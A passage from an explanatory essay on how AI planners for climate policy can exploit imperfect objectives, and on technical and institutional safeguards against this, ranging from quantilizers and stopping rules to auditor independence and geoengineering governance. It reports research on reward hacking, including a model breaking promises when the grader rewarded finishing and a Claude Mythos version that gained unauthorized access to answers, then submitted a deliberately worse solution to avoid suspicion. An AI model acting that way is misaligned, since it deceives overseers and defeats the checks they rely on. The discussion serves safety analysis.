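More reinforcement learning made the model much more responsive to what it had learned about the grader. The same trend appeared in harmless coding style choices when averaged over 14 evaluations, though its strength varied between evaluations. In another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, training the model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

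This is strong evidence about those models on those tasks, but weaker evidence about released products, which do receive safety training. Neither study involved a climate decision, but the mechanism would matter to a ministry that trained a planner with an automated grader, because the planner might learn to satisfy whatever the grader checked, even if the ministry wrote a broad objective.

### Interested people and lobbying

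Credit developers and fuel producers profited from lenient rules, but an AI planner has no financial stake in them. On this view, past failures are evidence of what conflicts of interest do, but weak evidence of how an optimizer searches for solutions.

One reply is that a profit-seeking company is itself an optimizer with a narrow objective. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, another paper by Russell, cites Danny Hillis's comparison of uncontrollable AI systems to fossil fuel corporations that maximize profit at the expense of humanity's future. *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, a summary of the lectures, reports Russell's view that blaming corporations is silly because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". That view understates companies' influence on the rules. An AI planner that can't lobby lacks one of the main tools companies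 use to keep a bad metric in place.

The failure does not require self-interest, though. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives the example of teachers who prepare pupils for a particular examination instead of helping them understand the subject, and many of those teachers surely care about their pupils. The geoengineering simulations are an even clearer example, because nobody profited when Dubey's land-mean optimizer dried out the equator.

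The objection therefore weakens the historical evidence but does not defeat the argument. Carbon credits show what people with a stake in the result do with a bad metric, and they are a good guide to what those people would do with AI tools. For an AI planner with no stake in the result, simulations are better evidence, but there are only a few.

### More objectives and better monitoring

AI could also make objectives less narrow, because it offers tools that the designers of the early credit rules didn't have. A neural network can process whole maps of rainfall and temperature, and a language model can list a hundred possible side effects of a plan in a minute.

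So far, researchers have made little use of this capacity. JUSTICE and Quan's network each had at most two goals. Someone still has to choose which side effects enter the objective and how much weight each one gets. Physical limits also remain. For example, Brody's optimizer could not add a sixth climate target to its five.

Better monitoring narrows the gap only where someone can observe the missing quantity, and it detects slow harm late. A measurement also doesn't help if the objective leaves it out. For example, the US fuel tax credit leaves out the government's own estimate of emissions from land-use change.

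An AI system may also adapt to the monitoring. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a version of its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to a task's correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Models that understand what people mean

A current language model asked to de-acidify the oceans would probably give an answer that accounted for people's need for oxygen, even if the request didn't mention it. Before such models existed, the roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly argued that a program clever enough to subvert society would have to understand the problems it was causing.

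Russell replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a machine may well have information about the problems but will disregard them if its objective omits them. Similarly, getting better at driving does not make a driver refuse to go to certain addresses. The argument holds for a machine with a fixed formula, such as Quan's network, which has no information about people. It is weaker for language models, because their training includes human judgments of whole answers, which can penalize a harm that nobody wrote into a formula.

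The o3 experiment is a better reply. The late version often spelled out the choice between its promise and the task in its reasoning, yet it still broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing. It kept the promise in 91 percent of trials when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty, so it was able to do what people wanted, but understanding what they wanted was not enough to make it do so. A model's grasp of intent is an advantage over a formula, but its designers need evidence that the model will act on that intent when the score rewards something else.

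### The cost of not optimizing

Refusing to use a powerful planner also harms people, because money spent on weak climate measures could have prevented more deaths elsewhere. A narrow objective can be a poor choice and still be better than none, as in the invented city. If the city distrusted all objectives and split its $10 million equally among the landfill, the homes and the buses, the total benefit would be about $25.3 million. The tons-only plan yields $26 million, and the best plan yields $35 million.

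Russell considers the complaint that people who warn about AI ignore its benefits, and answers that there will be no benefits if the risks go unmanaged. His example is nuclear power, where worldwide capacity grew from 1991 to 2010 at about a tenth of the rate just before the Chernobyl accident. This is a good reason to prevent accidents, but it also supports the complaint. Coal and gas supplied some of the electricity that the unbuilt reactors would have generated, so the caution that followed the accident harmed the climate.

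This objection does not affect the four premises, but it limits what follows from them. The premises can justify checking a planner's recommendations or limiting how hard it optimizes, but justifying a ban would require a further argument that the alternative is better.

### Which premises survive

All four premises survive in a narrower form:

1. The wider a planner's reach, the more its objective is likely to leave out.
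2. Optimization often damages omitted outcomes, mainly when they compete with the measured one.
3. AI systems already find loopholes in software tests. Whether they can find more in climate rules than a market full of interested sellers is unknown, though it seems likely to become true.
4. Feedback is too slow to correct mistakes in some parts of the climate, especially when the program itself expands quickly.

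The argument also depends on the unstated premise about authority, which is the premise people control most directly. A planner that adjusted a global aerosol program every month, faster than anyone could review the reasons for each change, would meet nearly all of these conditions. Few if any apply to a planner that ranks insulation projects for a city council, and an ordinary audit would probably catch its mistakes.

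## Safeguards in the design of an AI planner

An AI planner that can reshape a region or the climate needs more than an ordinary audit. Its designers can also build in safeguards, but no single safeguard catches every kind of error.

### Several objectives and a choice between plans

A planner with several objectives can search for the whole Pareto front and leave the choice of plan to people, as JUSTICE does with temperature and output. They then don't have to set a dollar value on a hectare of forest in advance, and they can see how much a gain in one objective worsens the others.

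*Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution* (Young, Francon and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI planner for land use. A neural network was trained on simulations of past land-use change to predict carbon emissions. An evolutionary search then looked for plans that kept emissions low and changed little land. With about 20 percent of the land changed, one plan absorbed 18 tons of carbon per hectare, compared with 14 for the better of two simple rules.

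Neither of the two original objectives covered food, and the plan got much of its carbon storage by turning cropland into forest. The researchers then added a third objective, to change as little cropland as possible. One of the new plans spared some cropland by converting more pasture instead. The search can move the damage to anything the objectives leave out.

A chart axis also shows an average, which can hide where the changes fall. The first plan beat the simple rule on average, but it did better on both objectives in only one of 24,204 test locations. It made very large changes in a few places where they saved the most carbon. People who live there would need to see a map as well as a chart.

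Adding objectives makes it harder to choose a plan because fewer plans can be ruled out. If 1,000 plans have unrelated scores, about 7 are undominated (no other plan scores better on every objective) with two objectives, 29 with three and 157 with five. Charts that show only two objectives at a time can also mislead. *Strategic Investment Decision Making for Value Creation in Energy Transition* (2026) trained an energy investment planner 15 times with different weights on three objectives. Profit and emissions generally rose together, but the relationship between emissions and the third objective depended strongly on the weight given to profit.

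### Hard limits instead of weights

If a planner's objective counts harm only as a weighted penalty, the planner will choose a harmful plan when its gains elsewhere are large enough, whereas a hard limit on harm rules that plan out. For example, a planner comparing two aerosol plans for four regions might score each plan as the percentage of warming removed, minus half the sum of the regions' percentage losses of rain.

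| Plan | Warming removed | Rain lost in regions 1 to 3 | Rain lost in region 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | None | 30% | 90 − 15 = 75 |
| B | 80% | 5% each | 5% | 80 − 10 = 70 |

Using the weighted sum, the planner picks Plan A, which causes a drought. A floor that requires every region to keep at least 90 percent of its rain rules out Plan A, so the planner picks Plan B. Raising the weight on rain from 0.5 to 1.2 would also favor Plan B, by 56 to 54. But if the planner then found a plan that removed 95 percent of the warming and caused the same drought, that plan would score 59 and the planner would pick it.

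Here, the floor reduces cooling by 10 percentage points. It also puts no penalty on a loss of 9.9 percent, and an optimizer will often choose a plan very close to the limit. If the planner predicts a loss of 9.5 percent and the prediction has a standard error of 3 points, the chance of breaking the limit is about 43 percent. To keep that chance to 5 percent in any one region, the predicted loss would have to be no more than about 5 percent. Setting too many limits can also rule out every plan.

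A limit can also fail when the prediction it relies on is wrong. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that uses an imperfect predictor to pick the best of several candidate movements. With a weighted score, the robot could choose a movement that the predictor had marked as unsafe, because that movement made good progress on the task. A strict safety filter prevented this, but it let through unsafe movements that the predictor missed. With one type of predictor error, the filter passed an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when the robot had 5 candidates and in 161 when it had 75.

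Designers can also write a limit that has no effect. Yao (2026), in *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin*, trained a planner to raise the dollar value of the services that land provides. The main version adds 35 percent to the value of crops to represent regenerative farming. This makes crops the most valuable use the planner can choose, and the planner expands them over rangeland. One rule forbids new crops or buildings beside water, whatever they are worth. Another ends a run if the amount of water the land returns to the air drops too far, but Yao set the permitted drop at 100 percent, so that rule can never apply. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out that constraints move the difficulty from writing a good objective to writing good constraints.

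### Held-out outcomes that trigger a halt

Limits protect only the outcomes that designers thought to include. To look for other damage, designers can monitor a held-out outcome, as Dubey's team did with rainfall, and decide in advance what reading will halt the program.

A separate measure can also show that a rising score no longer reflects better performance. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model rewarded for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Its score climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while a separate measure of its true performance stayed near zero.

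An alarm for harmful plans loses its value once designers use it to select plans. Suppose an alarm catches 90 percent of harmful plans, its misses are random, and harmful plans score so well that they fill the planner's top 100 places. Designers who work down the list until a plan doesn't trigger the alarm will need about ten tries, and they will almost certainly approve a harmful plan. Training the planner to avoid triggering the alarm would be worse, because the planner would then be searching for plans that the alarm misses.

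An outcome can't be both a target and an independent test. If designers include rainfall in the objective, they need another test, such as river flow or crop yields. Leaving an outcome out of the objective may also result in a worse plan, because the planner can't use it to compare options.

Natural variation causes false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent each year, a 20-year program has a 64 percent chance of at least one unnecessary halt. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection of real harm. A large aerosol program would have to halt gradually, because a sudden stop would cause termination shock.

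### Stopping the search early

The formal results on Goodhart's law suggest that limited optimization can be safe where unlimited optimization is not. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop optimizing.

An AI planner's policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides. Each reward function has a direction in which total reward rises fastest. The angle θ between the directions for the true goal and the proxy measures how much the two disagree.

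Training starts with a policy inside the shape that contains all possible policies, and moves it in the direction that increases the proxy reward. This also increases the true reward as long as θ, the angle between the proxy and true reward directions, is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches one of the shape's flat sides and can go no further in that direction. Training can then increase the proxy reward only by moving the policy along that side, which may lower the true reward.

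For example, suppose the proxy's arrow and the true arrow both have a length of 1, but the proxy's points due east and the true one points 40 degrees north of east. One step east adds 1 to the proxy and 0.77 to the true reward. The policy then reaches a side that runs 60 degrees south of east. One step along it adds 0.5 to the proxy but subtracts 0.17 from the true reward.

Designers don't know where the true arrow points, but they may be able to put an upper limit on θ. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

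proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow.

With θ at 40 degrees, the threshold is 0.64. The rule permits the steps east, which gain 1 each, and forbids the slide, which gains 0.5. Karwowski and colleagues proved that a step whose gain is below the threshold would reduce the reward under at least one possible true goal within the angle θ, while a step at or above the threshold would not reduce it under any of them. Along the steepest path, the gain per unit of distance never increases, so once it falls below the threshold it stays there. Stopping at that point guarantees that the true reward has not fallen on the way, and gives the highest worst-case true reward of any point on the path.

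The guarantee comes from assuming the worst about the true reward, so the rule also forbids some steps that would improve it. If the side had run 60 degrees north of east instead, a step along it would have added the same 0.5 to the proxy and 0.94 to the true reward, but the rule would still have forbidden it.

The researchers tested the rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids and random networks of situations. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. With it, the true reward never fell, but stopping early gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the true reward on average, depending on the type of world. Most runs therefore lost reward to prevent a fall that would not have happened. That loss is worth accepting when the harm would be irreversible, but not when a planner's mistakes are easy to undo.

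The guarantee also fails if θ is larger than the designers think. Experts could estimate θ by scoring a sample of plans themselves. But if the simulator does not model rivers, neither arrow can reflect damage to them, and the measured angle will look misleadingly small.

Later research has looked for limits with smaller drawbacks. Laidlaw and colleagues keep the planner close to a trusted base policy by subtracting from the proxy reward a penalty that grows as the planner's behavior departs from that policy. They proved a minimum improvement in true reward, and their result allows a weaker penalty when the proxy tracks the true reward well under the base policy. In tests that included traffic control and pandemic policy, penalizing differences in the situations the planner reached worked better than penalizing differences in its actions alone. This would matter for aerosols, because small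 changes in each month's release can add up to a very different climate.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the distance optimization can safely move a policy from its starting point grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons between options. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would only about double that distance and raise the achievable improvement by about 41 percent. More feedback helps, but too slowly to match a planner whose search expands much faster.

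*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a more practical method. It proves that, for several common ways of selecting among a model's answers, the expected true reward has at most one peak as selection gets stricter. Designers who have true scores for a sample of answers can therefore estimate where the peak is and stop there, though true scores would be much harder to get for a climate planner.

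### Choosing from the better options

A quantilizer limits how selective the final choice is. *New paper* (2015), a post from the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes Jessica Taylor's idea. Designers start with a base distribution of options, such as the plans that experienced human planners would propose. The quantilizer ranks these by score and picks one at random from the top share *q*, for example the top 10 percent.

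A quantilizer that draws from the top fraction *q* of options makes no option more than 1 ÷ *q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one plan in a thousand in that distribution is disastrous but scores very well, a quantilizer that draws from the top 10 percent will choose a disastrous plan at most 1 percent of the time. The limit rises to 10 percent if it draws from the top 1 percent, and to 100 percent, which is no protection, if it draws from the top 0.1 percent.

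The drawback is that the quantilizer usually does not choose the best plan, even when that plan's score is accurate. The protection also depends on the base distribution. Regional governments have drawn up many land-use plans that could supply one, but there is no record of sensible plans for a global aerosol program. *MONA* (2025) also notes that it is hard to choose a suitable value of *q*.

Repeated choices weaken the protection further. A quantilizer that makes ten decisions in a row, each from the top 10 percent of options, can make a particular sequence up to 10 billion times as likely as it was in the base distribution. A planner that adjusts aerosols every month would therefore need to choose among whole programs instead of choosing each month's adjustment separately.

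Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the quantilizer's guarantee is the best available when the proxy overstates performance and the base options are reasonably good. When the proxy may understate performance, either full optimization or imitation offers a better guarantee. Quantilizers beat a full optimizer in all three simple games tested. A quantilizer did clearly better than a program that imitated human players in one game and somewhat worse in the other two. If the human plans are already good, copying them may be enough.

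Khattar and colleagues tried a related method that chooses movements at random but favors high-scoring ones. With one type of predictor error, it raised the share of tasks that the robot completed safely from 48.7 to 53.0 percent. No single setting worked best for every type of error.

### Testing across models and choosing by poor cases

Testing an AI planner's proposals in a second model should expose errors specific to the first. Young and colleagues trained several predictors and found large differences. A neural network trained on western European data had an average error of 0.025 tons of carbon per hectare there and 0.277 in South America. A random forest, another type of predictor, was slightly more accurate worldwide but badly underestimated the effects of large changes in land use. Optimizers tend to propose large changes, so average accuracy was a poor guide to which predictor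 to trust.

All these predictors learned from the same carbon model, so comparing them could not reveal that model's errors. An independent check would need a different carbon model or field measurements.

When models disagree, designers need a rule for choosing a plan. The next table shows the benefits of three invented plans under each model, in millions of dollars. A plan's regret under a model is how far its benefit falls short of the best plan's.

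| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 100 | −40 | 60 | −40 | 92 |
| Y | 60 | 55 | 50 | 55 | 50 | 60 |
| Z | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 52 | 68 |

Plan X has the best average result but loses money if Model 3 is right. Plan Z has the best worst case. Plan Y has the smallest maximum regret, giving up 2 in its worst case for gains of 8 and 3 in the others. Plan Y looks the most sensible here, but regret depends on which plans are compared, so adding an unattractive fourth plan could change the ranking.

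Climate planners use robust decision making, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for cases where experts cannot agree on probabilities. Analysts test a proposed plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions in which it fails, such as a long drought combined with fast population growth, then revise the plan and test it again. Water planners have used this approach for the Colorado River. Decision-makers learn which assumptions a plan depends on, though the method doesn't produce a single best plan.

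A planner can apply the same caution to its objective. Karwowski and colleagues derived a training method that maximizes the worst-case reward over every possible true goal within the angle θ. The method searches over all policies, while early stopping selects only from those along one training path.

Choosing plans by their results in poor cases gives up some of the expected benefit. One bad model can also rule out good plans. For example, a planner that had to satisfy every emulator in Henn's comparison, including those in which warmer oceans cooled the land, might reject every useful plan. If the planner optimizes its worst score across several models, it will start to exploit errors that the models share. Designers should therefore keep at least one model out of the search and use it only for the final test.

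### Asking before acting

Russell proposes replacing fixed objectives with machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from them. This uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask before acting. Suppose a planner thinks a project has an 80 percent chance of being worth $10 million to the people affected and a 20 percent chance of costing them $30 million, depending on what they value. Acting at once has an expected value of $2 million. If the planner first asks someone who knows what they value, and drops the project if the answer is no, the expected value rises to $8 million. If that person is wrong a quarter of the time, it is still $4.5 million.

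This addresses errors in the objective that no model or limit reflects, which the other safeguards can miss. But the incentive to ask shrinks as the planner becomes more confident. If it puts the chance of a good result at 99 percent, asking adds only $0.3 million, and a delay costing $1 million would be enough to make it act alone, even if its confidence is misplaced.

Early stopping can help decide when a planner should ask for feedback. Karwowski and colleagues outline a procedure in which the planner optimizes until the stopping rule applies, gets a more accurate reward function, and continues. They proved that this procedure reaches the best policy for the true goal if the reward functions become arbitrarily accurate. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a way to correct a proxy using people's preferences. In simple settings, the method's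 total shortfall is guaranteed to grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

Both guarantees assume that people's answers give accurate information about the goal. But officials who are asked hundreds of questions may say yes out of habit, and they may know nothing about the people a plan affects. Answering questions also takes time, so this safeguard suits forest planning much better than running a power grid.

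### One land-use planner and six safeguards

A hypothetical province asks an AI planner to store as much carbon as possible. The planner proposes planting trees on 300,000 hectares: 100,000 of cropland, 50,000 of dry hills and 150,000 of grassland marked as unused on maps. Its emulator predicts that each hectare will absorb 10 tons of carbon dioxide a year, or 3 million tons a year in total.

The plan has five faults. It would remove much of the province's food supply, and the trees would take 30 percent of the water from one district's river. Trees in the dry hills would absorb only 2 tons per hectare, less than the plan assumes. Herders depend in dry years on part of the grassland that the plan treats as unused. Farmers across the border would clear forest to replace the lost crops.

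The province applies six safeguards one after another. It limits optimization with a quantilizer instead of early stopping, and does not use the held-out outcome until planting begins.

| Safeguard | Change to the plan | Predicted storage, million tons a year | Error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto front | Spares 80,000 ha of cropland, takes 40,000 ha more grassland | 2.6 | Most of the food loss |
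| Hard limit on river loss | Removes 30,000 ha of trees on grassland | 2.3 | Drying river |
| Quantilizer | Cuts planting in the dry hills to 10,000 ha | 1.9 | Most of the carbon overestimate |
| Second carbon model | Leaves the dry hills alone | 1.8 | The rest of the overestimate |
| Question to local officials | Spares 60,000 ha of grassland | 1.2 | Harm to herders |
| Held-out outcome: clearing across the border | Halts planting, then spares the last 20,000 ha of cropland | 1.0 | Leakage |

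The first safeguard, a Pareto front, compared plans on carbon and cropland but not on grazing, so it made things worse for the herders. The quantilizer drew from plans that local foresters might propose. Because foresters rarely plant trees on dry hills, this reduced the carbon error but did not identify it. The second model, based on field measurements, showed what was wrong.

The question about grassland worked only because the planner was unsure whether "unused" land mattered to anyone, and because a local official knew the herders. The held-out outcome revealed the leakage only after some farmers had cleared forest.

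With these safeguards, the province gave up 1.6 million tons of absorption a year to protect its food, river and herders. The original plan would actually have absorbed 2.6 million tons a year before leakage, compared with 1 million for the final one. People could reasonably disagree about whether the safeguards were worth this reduction, and some would want to relax the river limit or pay the herders for their land.

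None of the six safeguards would have helped the herders if the officials who answered the planner's question had wanted them gone.

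## Safeguards in institutions: who sets, measures and can stop the plan

Protecting the herders from hostile officials requires laws and people outside the software. Any large climate plan involves three powers: setting the objective, measuring the results and stopping the plan. If one ministry held all three, it could choose the carbon target, hire the surveyors who count the carbon, and decide whether the herders' complaint justified stopping the plan.

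### Who chooses the target

The proposed objective for solar geoengineering is often just a temperature. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, notes that people frequently define success as limiting or reversing the rise in global average temperature. Someone still has to choose the target. Kravitz's controller targeted the climate of 2020, but an island state losing land to the sea might want a cooler world, and a northern country with longer growing seasons might want a warmer one.

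Giving every country a veto would probably prevent any deployment. If each of 190 countries independently had a 95 percent chance of agreeing to a plan, the chance that all would agree would be about 1 in 17,000. Opponents of geoengineering may consider that the right result. A weaker protection would let each region set its own limits, such as the least rain it will accept, and have the planner search only among plans that respect them all. If no such plan exists, governments would learn that they cannot cool the planet without breaking some region's limit.

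Consultation gives regions much less power. The legal scholar Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues reject the idea that taking part in research governance can replace the power to decide, according to *Precaution means non-use* (2026), the University of Amsterdam's summary of their paper. African environment ministers asked for more than consultation in 2023, when they called for a global agreement not to use solar geoengineering.

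Negotiation exercises suggest that any agreement would be hard to reach. *Who decides?* (2026), from the British government research funder ARIA, describes three two-day simulations in which 35 academics, campaigners and policy experts played governments and other parties. No group agreed on a framework for aerosol injection. Players representing states used the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments, and they often overlooked the scientists in the room. Countries that could not produce or check evidence could not take part on equal terms. An AI planner could widen that gap, because a government that cannot run the planner's climate model cannot tell whether a plan meets its floor.

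Three role-playing exercises are limited evidence about real diplomacy, but the record at the United Nations is similar. Lazard counts two proposed resolutions on the subject at the UN Environment Assembly, and neither passed.

### Geoengineering rules in late 2026

No treaty sets a target for solar geoengineering or names anyone to choose one. A 1977 convention bans environmental modification for military or other hostile purposes, but not for peaceful ones. In 2010, parties to the UN biodiversity convention asked governments to avoid climate-related geoengineering, except for small studies, until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. That request is not binding, and the United States is not a party to the convention.

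In the United States, Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned geoengineering. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* reports that legislators in 29 states introduced 70 bills to restrict it in the latest session, and only one became law. A state ban stops releases from that state but cannot keep out haze that aircraft create elsewhere.

Alaska's Kenai Peninsula Borough, which has just under 60,000 people, chose permits instead, after a company surprised residents by testing cloud seeding nearby. On October 20, 2026, the borough passed a law requiring anyone who wants to modify the weather or climate to disclose their plans and seek a permit, or face a fine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) praises the law as a model for Congress, but suggests a more explicit standard for deciding who gets a permit.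 Without one, officials have little guidance on when to refuse an applicant.

European institutions are funding research on solar geoengineering while opposing its deployment. ARIA is spending £56.8 million on a program that includes governance studies and a few small outdoor experiments. In December 2024, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on deployment, international talks on a system to prevent it, and a review of the evidence every five to ten years. A UN Environment Programme paper of May 2026 similarly concluded that the technology is not currently viable but that continued research under global oversight is prudent. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues reject that position and oppose any development or outdoor experiments.

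Private companies are moving ahead under these incomplete rules. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that Stardust wants to sell to governments and has hired a Washington lobbying firm as it seeks regulation and federal contracts. A company that sells particles would earn more from a colder target. Make Sunsets, the balloon company, sells "cooling credits" and had 13 months of cash left in December 2026, according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026). The European advisers oppose such credits. The cooling from a credit is much shorter-lived than the carbon dioxide a buyer might use it to excuse.

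### Why a paid auditor approves

Carbon markets show the risk of letting organizations hire those who measure their results. SOMO's *The carbon offset industry on trial* (2026), an opinion article from a Dutch research group that is critical of offsets, points out that developers typically pay both the auditors and the certifiers. An auditor or certifier that refuses a project may lose the client.

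Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $20,000 a year from one developer and expects ten more years of work, worth $200,000. Approving a bad project carries a 5 percent chance of losing an accreditation worth $1 million, an expected loss of $50,000, so the auditor gains by approving. This incentive can matter even if few auditors lie outright, because a baseline involves many judgments and an auditor can give the client the benefit of the doubt on each one.

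Under independent assignment, a regulator picks the auditor and pays from a common fund, so an auditor who refuses to sign off does not lose the $200,000 in future work. Even the small risk of losing accreditation is then enough to make honesty the better choice.

The best evidence comes from a randomized trial of pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Under the usual system, in which plants chose and paid their auditors, the auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but the true share was 59 percent. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely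 to report a violation as compliance, and the plants cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment alone achieved. Carbon auditors also have a harder job, because a second inspector can't check a baseline the way they can check a smokestack reading.

### Open data, conservative crediting and buyer liability

An honest auditor can still approve a bad baseline if the rules allow it. Publishing project boundaries, survey results and code lets outsiders recalculate the credits, as West's team did for the 18 forest projects with enough public data. Sellers in these markets know far more than buyers, and in *Improving carbon credit markets*, Delacote, L'Horty and colleagues look for ways to correct this imbalance. Open data reduces it, though names need to be removed from household surveys.

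Under conservative crediting, a regulator issues fewer credits than the best estimate would support. If a project's estimated cut is 100,000 tons with a standard error of 30,000, a regulator who wants 90 percent confidence would issue about 62,000 credits. Halving the standard error would raise this to about 81,000, which gives developers a reason to measure better. But the standard error reflects only random error. If the method is biased and the real cut is 11,000 tons, 62,000 credits is still more than five times too many.

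Buyer liability requires a buyer to replace any credit that turns out to be empty. Suppose a replacement costs $40. A $5 credit with an 80 percent chance of being empty then costs $37 on average, while a $20 credit with a 10 percent chance costs $24. Without liability, a buyer who cares only about price chooses the $5 credit. Liability would also correct an AI purchasing system told to find the cheapest valid tons, provided it had realistic estimates of the chance that each credit is empty.

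California already makes buyers in its carbon market liable for invalid credits. The state has up to eight years to cancel a credit if, for example, the project overstated its cuts by more than 5 percent, and whoever used the credit must then replace it. But the state judges overstatement by its own formula. Owners who enrolled forest that already held more carbon than the baseline followed that formula, so their credits remained valid. Making buyers liable therefore enforces the regulator's definition of a real ton, even if that definition is flawed.

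### Article 6 and the integrity council

Article 6 of the Paris Agreement lets countries trade emissions cuts directly with each other (Article 6.2) or through a central market under a UN Supervisory Body (Article 6.4). The main safeguard in both is the corresponding adjustment, which stops two countries from counting the same cut. If a country emits 100 million tons and sells 10 million tons of cuts, it must report 110 million. A buyer that emits 50 million can then report 40 million, and the total remains 150 million.

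That adjustment keeps the accounts consistent but does not test whether the cut was real. To address this, the Article 6.4 rules require developers to set baselines below the emissions that would normally be expected and to lower them over time. The UN also cancels at least 2 percent of the credits so that trading reduces emissions overall. If 16 of every 100 credits were real, roughly what Probst and colleagues found for older projects, cancelling two would still leave 82 with no cut behind them. Stricter baselines could help much more. The UN accredits the auditors, but developers still choose and pay them.

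In the voluntary market, where companies buy credits by choice, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market awards a quality label to crediting methods that meet its ten principles. In August 2024, it refused the label to existing renewable energy methods covering about 236 million unused credits, nearly a third of the market. That decision seems right, given the Chinese wind farms that would have gone ahead without the credits. The council later approved Verra's newer forest method, even though developers can still choose sites where that method's risk map is wrong. The label therefore excludes some of the worst methods, but it is not evidence that a particular project cut emissions.

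Evidence from 2026 about the UN system is mixed. A UN body marked down one cookstove project's claims, but B&FT's *Carbon markets face scrutiny over transparency, accountability gaps* (2026) describes a report released during November's climate conference in Antalya that found weaknesses in transparency, accountability and environmental integrity under Article 6.

### The first Article 6.4 credits

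The dispute over the Myanmar cookstove project is about both the carbon accounting and the choice of what to count. The UN issued the project's first credits in February 2026. The Global Forest Coalition's *Carbon Credits Under Fire* (2026), a report by five campaign and research groups, finds that the project kept operating through government institutions after the army seized control of them in the 2021 coup. In October, more than 130 organizations asked the Supervisory Body to suspend the credits and order an independent investigation, according to the coalition's *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026).

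These groups include long-standing opponents of carbon offsets, so their estimates of over-crediting need an independent check. Their complaint about the army does not depend on those estimates. Credits are based on tons, so even a perfectly measured project would earn the same credits if it strengthened a government that was bombing the villages where the stoves were. The Straits Times reports that some buyers have withdrawn and that Verra has paused projects in Myanmar because of political risks and sanctions. The pause is a hard limit, so it applies no matter how many tons a project would save.

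The Supervisory Body will not consider the complaint until February 2027, a year after it issued the credits. By then, buyers may have used some of the credits to offset their own emissions, and cancelling the rest would not undo that.

### Increasing a cooling program in stages

A government could limit the damage from a bad aerosol plan by starting with small releases and increasing them only after the program passes tests. It should write these tests before the program starts, because once a hundred aircraft are flying, their operators and suppliers will have a reason to blame a dry year on chance rather than on the releases.

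Small stages are useful for learning how particles spread and how much sunlight a ton reflects, but they are a poor way to detect harm to a region's rainfall. Suppose a full program would cut one region's rainfall by 10 percent, smaller programs would cut it proportionally less, and natural rainfall varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 10 percent. The table shows how long observers would need to measure rainfall before the loss was twice its standard error, assuming they know the normal average exactly and each year's rainfall is independent of the others.

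| Program size | Rainfall lost | Years of measurement needed |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1% | 400 |
| One half | 5% | 16 |
| Full | 10% | 4 |

This supports a central objection from Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues that any program large enough to show the risks would also impose them. Methods that combine many kinds of evidence from many regions would shorten these times, though probably not enough for the smallest stage to show effects on rain. Staged growth therefore protects people mainly by keeping the program small while engineers find other faults. A fixed maximum size would be safer than a plan to keep growing until someone detects harm.

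Each decision point also needs a default in case governments disagree. Early on, the default should be that permission expires. At full scale, sudden expiry would be dangerous because of termination shock, so the default should be a gradual reduction.

### A gradual exit and a named authority

Suppose a program offsets 1°C of warming and, as in the earlier example of thermal inertia, 63 percent of any remaining temperature change happens every five years. If the haze vanished at once, the world would warm by about 0.63°C in five years, an average of 0.13°C a year. Reducing the haze evenly over 20 years would cause at most 0.05°C of warming a year. Warming from new emissions would add to both figures.

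The slower exit prolongs the harm that led to it. A region that had lost 10 percent of its rain would lose an average of 5 percent a year over those 20 years, or a full year's rain in total. A stop rule for a large program can only start a long reduction, so it has to trigger earlier than a rule for something that people can switch off at once.

The Centre for Future Generations' ARIA-funded study *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) asked 22 experts to assess possible futures. The deployments they considered defensible consistently came with faster emissions cuts, and the study concludes that a defensible program also needs a credible way to end it. Without those cuts, the warming masked by the cooling keeps growing, and each year of delay makes the phase-out longer or steeper.

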